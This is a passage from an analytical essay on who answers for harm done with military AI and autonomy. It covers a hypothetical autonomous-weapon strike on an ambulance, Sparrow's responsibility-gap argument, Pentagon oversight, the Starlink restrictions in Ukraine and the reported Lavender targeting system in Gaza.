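The last element is the duty to prevent or punish. The colonel could have prevented the death by choosing a smaller area or a shorter time, or by asking whether ambulances used the road. Afterwards she could ground the weapon and report the strike, but she would have no offender to punish. The treaty's causal requirement also cannot be met, because there are no crimes.

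Small changes to the story would change the result. If the sergeant had set the software to attack every vehicle, knowing that ambulances used the road, he would probably have committed a war crime. A colonel who watched him do it and said nothing would be a clear case of command responsibility. If she knew that an ambulance came every evening and released the weapon anyway, a prosecutor could charge her directly with the attack. The ICC generally requires intent and knowledge, which would be hard to prove. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. The charge against the colonel would be easier to bring if she had sent the weapon out again without a fix and it had hit a second ambulance.

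American military law sets a lower threshold for fault, because a court-martial can convict an officer of negligent dereliction of duty. The United States could also owe the families reparation under the law of state responsibility if the attack was unlawful. There are therefore several other routes to accountability when command responsibility fails. Command responsibility would also fail if a pilot had honestly mistaken the ambulance for a launcher. But an investigator could ask the pilot why he made that mistake, and his superiors could judge whether a careful pilot would have made it, whereas no person made the mistake in the valley.

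### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap for learning machines in general in 2004. Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied the idea to war in his paper *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom anyone could try for the crime. His argument runs as follows:

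1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. For Sparrow this is part of the minimum respect that people owe to their enemies, who are entitled to have someone answer for their lives.
2. A truly autonomous weapon acts on reasons that it has formed through its own learning and experience, so its makers and users cannot fully predict what it will do.
3. The designers are not responsible. If they warned the military of the weapon's limits, the military took the risk. And the more the machine learns for itself, the less its choices are theirs, much as parents stop answering for a child who has grown up.
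4. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence a truly autonomous weapon's choice of target but do not determine it.
5. The machine is not responsible, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine cannot suffer.
6. Nobody else is left, so using such weapons is unethical.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed.

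The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which describes a more sophisticated machine than the one in the valley. Software that mistakes a van for a truck has not formed reasons of its own. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, say that machines do not decide or choose anything and only execute processes. But they also show how part of Sparrow's problem remains even if machines have no agency. Large neural networks are opaque, meaning that neither users nor developers can reliably trace how an input led to an output. People who do not know what mistakes a system might make cannot set limits to prevent those mistakes. Their example is security software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a guard must act on the warning, he can check the video and see that the man has no weapon, but if the software controls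 an autonomous weapon, the weapon may kill the man before anyone notices the mistake.

The first premise is also open to doubt. A shell with a faulty fuse can kill a family even though everyone who made and fired it took proper care, yet few people conclude that artillery is unethical. Sparrow's defenders can reply that a shell, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not choose its victims. That difference matters if the weapon really chooses, but a weapon that misclassifies a target seems more like the faulty shell.

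### Three replies

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that the commander accepts the risk. Sparrow anticipated this, since officers already answer for long-range shells that may land off target, but he thought the comparison no longer held once the weapon chose its own targets. Still, the colonel in the valley released the weapon knowing that she could not predict which vehicle it would hit, so it seems fair to hold her responsible for that decision. The reply is convincing when the commander has honest test results and is free to refuse the weapon. It is much weaker if the vendor's figures were wrong or her superiors gave her nothing else to use. It also makes her answerable for taking a risk, which is different from killing the people in the ambulance, and she would have taken the same risk if the road had stayed empty.

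The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the chain of command already solves the problem, because it distributes responsibility across levels and limits what subordinates may do. On this view, the colonel answers for when and where she uses the weapon, her superiors for sending it to her unit, and the designers for how it recognises a truck. Directive 3000.09 fits this view well because it creates a record of who approved what. But an inquiry may find that each person did an acceptable job and bears too little of the blame to have to resign. The designers' share may also have no legal effect, because under *Koohi v. United States*, the court decision on the Vincennes, a vendor owes no duty of care to the people the military attacks.

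Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp went further in 2023 and denied that responsibility gaps exist. They argued that some harms are nobody's fault, and that when a harm is someone's fault, the blame is indirect and falls on the designers, manufacturers or regulators who let an unsafe machine into use. They saw the real problem as a control gap, meaning that some machines do not control their own behaviour well enough to keep their risks to a morally acceptable level.

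This third reply is the most useful for policy because it focuses on the period before anyone releases the weapon, when officials can still demand more tests or refuse approval. It does less for the families of the dead if the inquiry finds that every risk was acceptable. Compensation from the state could address part of their complaint, but they would still have no one to question.

A control gap can remain even after a human is put back into the process. Wood and Rebera point out that a supervisor may not understand the system, may be too slow to step in, or may trust the machine too much. They propose relying on the practical judgment and character of the people who deploy these weapons, along with a minimum knowledge of how the weapons work. A good officer, for example, might recognize that an enemy soldier is a lawful target and still see a reason to spare him. This is a sound argument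 for training, but it would not have helped much in the valley, where even a careful and virtuous colonel might have had no way of knowing that the software confused ambulances with launchers.

### Meaningful human command

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" of weapons, a term from treaty talks. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose "meaningful human command" instead, which would change what the military expects of the human. They object that "meaningful human control" assumes a fairly simple machine and a person who supervises it closely. They argue that as robots become more capable and one soldier has to handle many of them, such close supervision gives up the military advantage of having the robots.

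The difference comes from military doctrine. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over some of what subordinates do. Many Western armed forces also practise mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, then trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that result. Hepworth and colleagues examine how far machines could take the subordinate's role. For several principles, they conclude that machines could do so in some contexts but not in others.

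In the valley, the colonel would tell the weapon what she was trying to achieve and how much risk to civilians she would accept, as well as where to fly and for how long. This is a more honest description of what commanders of large numbers of drones will be able to do, and it leaves responsibility with a person. But mission command depends on a subordinate who understands the purpose and can answer for how he carried it out. A lieutenant who hit an ambulance would have to explain himself and might lose his career, neither of which a weapon can do. If the colonel trusts the weapon as she would trust a lieutenant, she remains fully responsible but gives up some of the control that made it fair to hold her responsible. The proposal would work best for machines that can recognise when a situation falls outside their orders and hand it back to a person.

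### The GAO's review

The directive requires the AI in a weapon to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles and with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the plan for carrying them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the plan's progress. As of April, the department had not completed 29 of the plan's 64 efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its 10 posts by February, and officials told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that closer cooperation could have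 eased.

The GAO also asked about 10 of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by NPR, describes the respondents as 10 officials who worked on the projects, while ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* describes them as 10 components of the department. Six respondents said they had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's six tenets of responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

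These answers do not prove that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. The auditors asked about the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, told NPR that a memo is not a binding instruction. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Ten answers are also weak evidence about 300 projects. It is arguably a good sign that six teams found risks, since a team that finds none may not have looked for them.

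The answers on monitoring are more worrying. The directive requires any weapon that needs the senior review to have a monitoring plan before it enters service. In the ambulance case, the military would learn through monitoring that the software had begun to confuse two kinds of vehicle. If the people who build a system do not know whether anyone will monitor it, a later commander may never receive the warning that she would be responsible for ignoring.

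The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and to address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, had told a hearing in May 2025 that the department often had "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times reported. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has put more emphasis on speed, including in an AI strategy memo of January 2026. He argued that month that moving too slowly was more dangerous than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. His argument is a serious one if an enemy is fielding such weapons faster, but it is not a reason to leave seven oversight posts empty. The GAO argued that filling them would help the department adopt AI more quickly.

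### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build robotic and autonomous systems and supply them to the whole military. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The announcement did not itself create the command; Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have a first working version by 1 October 2027. Owen West, a former marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, run the preparations, which the Pentagon calls Project Agincourt.

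Accounts differ on how much say Congress will have. Vincent reported that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm the commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The officials wrote in their memo that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress passes nothing. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and more limited buying powers.

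The plan could make the directive harder to follow in two ways. West and Strasiser wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the military buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Soldiers can often learn more about a drone from a week in the field than a laboratory learns in a year. But the directive separates exercises from operational use, and an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs the second approval, or a waiver, before its first use in combat, so the military cannot use combat to find out whether the weapon deserves that approval. The project also aims to adapt systems quickly, while the directive requires a new review whenever the algorithms or targets change substantially. Officials will feel pressure to call most changes minor or to ask for waivers.

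The second strain concerns who would answer for a mistake. A regional commander would still direct a strike like the one in the valley, but the new command would have helped to choose and develop the weapon. The directive lists the military departments, defence agencies and Special Operations Command as responsible for designing, testing and training for autonomous weapons. Other combatant commands have duties only as users. Unless the department amends that list, the officer in charge of developing autonomous weapons for the whole military would not have the directive's specific duties for developers.

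## Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. It is neither a weapon nor an AI system, but it comes up in debates about military AI because many remotely operated weapons depend on it. In RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), the researcher Sidharth Kaushal explained that sea-drone operators use the link to guide the craft and to watch video that helps them classify targets. If the link drops, nobody can steer the drone. A military that uses an AI model on a vendor's servers depends on the vendor in much the same way.

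After Russia invaded in February 2022 and destroyed or jammed Ukraine's other communications, the country soon came to rely on Starlink. By September, Musk was making decisions that affected particular Ukrainian operations.

### The refusal near Crimea

That month Ukraine tried to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with naval drones. When the Ukrainians discovered that Starlink did not work near the Crimean coast, they asked Musk to enable it there, and he refused. Nobody involved disputes these facts.

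The dispute is over whether Musk turned off Starlink coverage or it was already inactive before the request. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had "secretly told his engineers to turn off coverage" within 100 kilometres of the coast, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*. The Washington Post published the passage in September 2023, and readers took it to mean that Musk had disabled an attack in progress. Musk replied that the regions "were not activated" and that SpaceX had deactivated nothing.

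Isaacson corrected himself twice, according to Fortune (2023). On a Friday he wrote that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and the next day he admitted that he had misunderstood Musk and that the policy was in place before the night of the attack. In The Washington Post's slightly different correction, which The Daily Wire reproduced, Musk "had already disabled" coverage near the coast before the attack began. It remains unclear whether SpaceX withdrew coverage from the area or never provided it.

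Isaacson maintained in Fox News' *'Elon Musk' author clarifies claim on Ukraine strike* that it was "the same point" whatever the timing, since Musk had still decided against allowing the attack. He was right about how much power Musk had, but the timing matters for blame, because cutting off drones already under way is worse than declining to extend a service.

Musk said he refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation". According to KRDO, he said the request came from "government authorities" and was obviously aimed at sinking most of the fleet at anchor. This is a stronger argument than a general dislike of military customers, because Musk would have been enabling one attack whose purpose he knew, while a company that sells internet access to an army does not know what each message is for. He later said that US sanctions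 barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn it on.

The Ukrainian presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak replied, in a post quoted by Snopes (2023), that civilians and children were dying because of the refusal, since the surviving ships went on firing missiles at Ukrainian cities. Events also cast some doubt on Musk's forecast. When Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with naval drones in late October 2022, Russia responded by suspending its part in a grain export deal for a few days. But that raid did far less damage than the one Musk had feared, so it does not show how Russia would have reacted to losing most of its fleet.

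### The order during the Kherson offensive

Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to the Reuters text in Daily Asian Age's *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022 Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Ukrainian troops were then trying to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav, a town in the Kherson region. SpaceX's engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, the dishes that connect users to the satellites, according to Brovko's summary of the Reuters report.

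Troops lost communications, surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim. "The encirclement stalled entirely," a Ukrainian military official told Reuters, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022*. Ukraine still retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson later in the offensive. Ukranews' *Musk ordered to shut down Starlink in Ukraine during 2022 counteroffensive* attributed the order to fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons, a motive similar to the one reported for Crimea.

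SpaceX disputed the report but did not specify which details were wrong, according to National Herald's *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of breaching Starlink rules as dispute deepens*. The claim that Musk ordered the cutoff is an allegation from anonymous sources, but Ukrainian officials and advisers confirmed that service failed near the front. If the sources are right, Beryslav is a clearer example than Crimea of a vendor cutting off a service in use, because the Ukrainians lost working service in the middle of an offensive planned around it. At Crimea, they had wrongly assumed they had service.

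### How SpaceX controls the service

SpaceX can restrict a terminal by its location, its identity or its speed. The company can tell roughly where each terminal is and block service in chosen areas, which is called geofencing. Starlink has never worked on Russian territory, for example. Drones that relied on it lost their connection near the border and switched to other links, including mobile networks with Russian SIM cards, an analyst said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones*.

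Geofencing works poorly where the two armies are close together, because both may be using terminals in the same area. By early 2026 Russia was fitting attack drones with terminals, which let its operators steer the drones in real time over long distances. Ukraine's government responded in February with a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocked the rest. According to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*, civilians registered at a public service centre, while soldiers used Delta, the military's digital system.

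Ukraine's elected government chose the policy and decided which terminals belonged on the list, but SpaceX had to apply it because it controlled the network. At first the list changed once a day, and UNN's *How Starlink verification works in Ukraine* told users to expect a wait of up to 48 hours. Serhii Beskrestnov, then an adviser to the defence minister, claimed in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. He had an interest in saying so, but he also admitted that some Ukrainian troops had problems because they had not registered private terminals in time.

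The third control is a speed limit, which can disconnect a terminal on a fast drone but not one on a truck. Ukraine cannot lift a speed limit or extend coverage by itself, and SpaceX can limit speed or coverage without a list from Ukraine.

### The Pentagon's contract and Starshield

In 2022 donors, governments and SpaceX itself paid for Ukraine's Starlink service. That September SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, and Musk withdrew the request after it became public. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for some offensive purposes, including drone attacks.

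The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had a contract with SpaceX to provide satellite services to Ukraine, but withheld the terms, citing operational security. Isaacson wrote that SpaceX had agreed to sell the US military control over some of the equipment, so that the US government would decide how Ukraine used it. That would be a sensible answer to the Crimea problem, but outsiders cannot check whether the contract stops SpaceX from limiting the service, or what penalty the company would face if it did.

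After Isaacson's book appeared, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation, and Jack Reed, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said its members were looking into the issue. Their questions did not lead to publication of the contract's terms.

Ukraine's military now also uses Starshield, SpaceX's version of the service for governments. According to *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer and has bought some dedicated satellites, but Starshield still uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone. The US government can therefore have the right to decide how Ukraine uses Starshield while SpaceX keeps the technical ability to change the service.

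Ukraine also wanted to use Starlink inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in August 2026 that he had asked President Trump to approve this after hearing that SpaceX had apparently agreed. The plan would have cost more than $1 billion. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, Zelensky says that Trump later told him Musk had refused, and that others explained that Musk saw the plan as a possible major escalation. If that is accurate, Trump treated Musk's refusal as final.

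### The slowdown of October 2026

On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones began losing their connection above about 160 kilometres per hour. The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) explained that this was a particular problem for interceptor drones, which might never catch their Russian targets if they slowed down to stay connected. Some units lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds even at 110 to 120 kilometres per hour and cancelled missions. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Zelensky, said in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) that the armed forces had received no warning. On 24 October, the defence ministry reported stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour.

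Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop its attacks on Russian oil refineries, which he blamed for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. Musk had written that Zelensky had "gone too far". Anonymous sources then gave Reuters and The Wall Street Journal conflicting accounts of who had ordered the slowdown.

Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message that Starshield needed slowing. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave the order. In its report, which Hindustan Times published as *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, some officials said he had acted alone, while one person said he had spoken to Trump and other senior officials beforehand. SpaceX representatives reportedly called the White House during the uproar to seek agreement on a message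 that the two sides had coordinated. The accounts would be compatible if someone in the White House wanted the slowdown and Musk told his engineers to carry it out, but no one has publicly confirmed that.

The named officials did little to clear this up. Musk wrote on 14 October that the US government owns and controls Starshield and that any limits are up to the military and the president. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon had issued no directive and that Starlink could make decisions about its own terms of service. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). Trump denied ordering it and told reporters, "I wouldn't tell you if I did know," according to KJZZ's *Musk says SpaceX did restrict Starlink* (2026). He later said he had told Musk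 to "put it back", according to The Vanguard USA's *Musk says SpaceX throttled Starlink as Ukraine speeds return* (2026).

On 24 October Musk acknowledged a restriction on commercial Starlink but denied responsibility for Starshield. He said, without giving evidence, that Ukraine had broken the terms of service by using Starlink for offensive drone strikes and that the "loophole was closed last week". He also argued that such strikes would make the system "fair game" for attack, which is a reasonable worry for a company whose satellites serve millions of civilians.

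Musk said Starlink's commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use", but according to the terms quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), Starlink is not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry". Read literally, that wording covers an interceptor drone protecting a power station as well as a drone attacking Russian troops. SpaceX can therefore choose which military uses to tolerate, and Ukraine cannot predict that choice from the terms.

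Beskrestnov said long-standing restrictions on the commercial system make offensive use impossible, according to Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026). In a fuller version of his reply, he said that terminals in Ukraine stop working above 70 to 90 kilometres per hour and so could not support medium-range or deep strikes. Neither he nor Musk has proved his case. Beskrestnov's argument does not rule out short-range strikes, and a Ukrainian military source had put the commercial limit at 160 kilometres per hour.

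### Who would have answered

No court was likely to hold Musk liable for refusing to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea. Command responsibility did not apply, because he controlled no troops and declining to extend an internet service is not a war crime. The United States would not have been liable either, since a private company's decision is not an act of the state merely because the company is American. Ukraine might have sued for breach of contract, but no known contract promised coverage off Crimea.

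A claimant would have a slightly stronger case over the reported Kherson order. American law sometimes holds people liable if they start helping someone and then stop in a way that leaves that person worse off. A soldier's family could argue that his unit had relied on Starlink and gone into battle without a backup. They would still have to prove that the lost connection caused his death, and persuade a judge that a rule courts developed for rescues and similar situations also applies on a battlefield.

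Political accountability was just as lopsided. A Ukrainian commander whose attack failed had to explain it to his superiors, even though he could not have restored the connection. Musk controlled SpaceX, so neither a minister nor its other shareholders could readily remove him. Congress could have called him to testify and the Pentagon could have threatened SpaceX's contracts, but those steps would have put pressure on a supplier only after the event.

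The Biden administration could also have answered for the decision on Crimea if it had made it itself. Like Musk, it was wary of escalation, and in 2022 it refused to send Ukraine the longest-range missiles for the Himars launcher. Biden might well have reached the same conclusion as Musk, with better intelligence about how Russia would react, and voters and Congress could then have judged him for it. Instead, the administration could leave an awkward choice to a businessman and avoid defending it in public.

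In October 2026 more people were formally responsible, but it was harder to find out who had made the decision. If the White House ordered the Starshield slowdown, the president answers for it, and Congress can question Hegseth about what the Pentagon did. If Musk ordered it alone, the government has to explain why a supplier could restrict a service the government supposedly controlled. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, called for Hegseth to testify. According to h.ua, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, announced an inquiry and planned to refer the matter to the Pentagon's inspector general.

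Foreign governments had even less control over the decision. Poland pays for Ukraine's Starlink subscriptions, and its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, asked Musk on X whether he was "playing politics with your products again", according to Hindustan Times' *Musk says Trump in charge after Ukraine blames SpaceX's Starshield*. Poland could stop paying, but Ukrainian troops would be the first to suffer. An American investigator has a better chance of getting an answer, because someone had to change the settings that limited the drones' speed, and SpaceX probably has a record of who did it and when. Messages or call logs may also show who asked for the change.

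## Israeli targeting in Gaza and Microsoft's withdrawal of services

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240, and Israel went to war in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers have since alleged that they approved air strikes on people selected by software, after checks lasting about 20 seconds. Almost two years into the war, Microsoft cut off part of the cloud service that the Israeli military reportedly used to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

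### How Lavender reportedly chose people

The main account of the software is *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to find targets.

The officers said that before the war the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff built a case against each one by hand. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target of this kind, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, most of whom Israel had never tracked, so the army turned to a decision-support system called Lavender.

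Staff trained Lavender to recognise characteristics shared by known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and gives examples of what might raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets had 37,000 names.

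About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers accept Lavender's names without examining the intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human". A second program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and the air force then bombed the home. Two of the officers said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 for some commanders.

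The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), they called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. They said their directives require an analyst to examine every target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike. They also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

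Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer said earlier. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's AI centre told an audience at Tel Aviv University that the army had a system for finding "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. An intelligence officer separately told the Associated Press that Lavender scored people by probability, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). The scoring is therefore better supported than the 20-second approvals, for which the evidence comes from unnamed officers.

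Those officers disagree on some points. One said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, which would be about when the army reportedly began accepting Lavender's names automatically. Another said the generous casualty limits lasted for most of his service. People who worked in different operations rooms would be expected to differ, but the disagreement is a reason to treat their figures as recollections. The IDF could also be describing its rules accurately while the officers describe how people broke or bypassed them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) did find that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

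### Twenty seconds, and one name in ten

If the officers' figures are right, a list of 37,000 names with an error rate of 10 per cent contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. That number is uncertain because the error rate came from a sample. If staff checked 300 names, for example, the true rate could plausibly have been between 6.6 and 13.4 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. These are estimates of potential targets, not deaths, and the investigation does not establish how many of these people the army attacked.

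The error rate also depended on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of a Hamas operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. People added this way resembled known militants less closely, so a check at a higher threshold would not have covered them. Another officer said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would have taught the software to look for people like them.

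Even if one in ten names on the list were wrong, the software could still have cleared more than 99 per cent of civilians. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 wrong names would be about one resident in 600. But only the one in ten error rate matters to an officer approving strikes, because it is the chance that a man on the list is there by mistake.

In 20 seconds an officer can read a name and listen to a few seconds of a phone call, but cannot go through months of intercepts or find out who has been carrying a phone. The officers said they only had to establish that the target was male, since the military wings had no women. This check would catch a militant's phone that his wife was now using, but not one he had given to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

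Ten officers working eight hours a day could approve 37,000 names in under three days at 20 seconds each, or in 11 weeks at ten minutes each. But B. said he handled dozens of names a day, and 50 names at 20 seconds each would have taken him about 17 minutes. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about four hours, which would have been hard to fit around other duties but not impossible. On average, about five of those 50 names would have been wrong, and the chance that all 50 were right was about one in 200.

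Two of the officers defended the method. One said that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepts some mistakes. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, because a grieving officer might have been wrong more than one time in ten even with a thick file, and the investigation gives no error rate for the old manual process. But that process had covered only a few dozen senior commanders, so even if it was no more accurate, it could not have produced thousands of mistakes in a few weeks.

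### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested it in 2024 with simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its mark and had to say which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

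Familiarity with AI affects how far people defer to it. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course could therefore make an officer more likely to over-rely on AI.

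Few such experiments use soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants judge whether ten aircraft are friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They first answer alone, then see a recommendation from a supposed teammate. The teammate may be an AI or a human analyst, and the advice may be confident or unsure, right or wrong. Because the AI and human teammates give the same kinds of wrong advice, the experiment can distinguish deference to machines from deference to any adviser.

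All these participants had seen some evidence themselves before they received the advice. An officer approving Lavender's names reportedly started with the machine's answer and was not required to check anything else. B. also said his superiors shouted for more targets, a pressure the participants did not face, so the experiments may understate how readily people defer in a war.

Automation bias may also be the wrong explanation for much of what the officers described. It occurs when a person who is supposed to check a machine's output trusts it too much. These officers said the army had told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Better training or a clearer screen would not have helped an officer told to confirm that a voice was male. If anyone trusted the machine too much, it was whoever decided that a 90 per cent score on one sample made further checking unnecessary.

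### Who answers for a nominal approval

The officer who approved a name is the easiest person to identify. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a 20-second check is hard to defend if there was time for a longer one. But failing to verify a target is not by itself the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. For any one name, the officer could say that he believed the man was a militant, that he was probably right, and that he had followed the procedure he was given.

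A prosecutor could answer that the officer approved names by the dozen and, because he knew the error rate, knew that some of the 50 people on his list would be civilians. The ICC treaty treats a person as intending a consequence if he knows it will happen in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the officer never knew which of them were civilians, and that the crime concerns a particular attack. The prosecutor's argument would be novel, and it would be harsh to use it against a junior officer who had not designed the process.

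If the allegations are true, the people who set the thresholds deserve more blame. They had the test results and more time to think. They decided what score made someone a target, how much checking to require and how many civilians could die. The ICC treaty makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 deaths for every junior militant would be strong evidence in such a case, because it would mean nobody had weighed the harm to a particular household. When a man was on the list by mistake, his death brought no military advantage, yet the allowance still applied. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State has said the usual allowance for a low-level commander was zero. The IDF says it assesses every strike individually, so a court would first have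 to establish that a fixed allowance existed.

A prosecutor could charge someone who ordered an unlawful policy without relying on command responsibility, but the order may be hard to find. One officer told +972 that when the pace of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", and that senior officers did not make such decisions. An inquiry into who widened the list could therefore end with a fairly junior officer.

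Israel would answer for any unlawful strike under the law of state responsibility. It faces a genocide case at the International Court of Justice, and in November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, as TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”* noted. The ICC's public summary of the warrants focused on starvation and the blocking of aid. It also cited the two men's alleged responsibility, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians, but did not mention Lavender.

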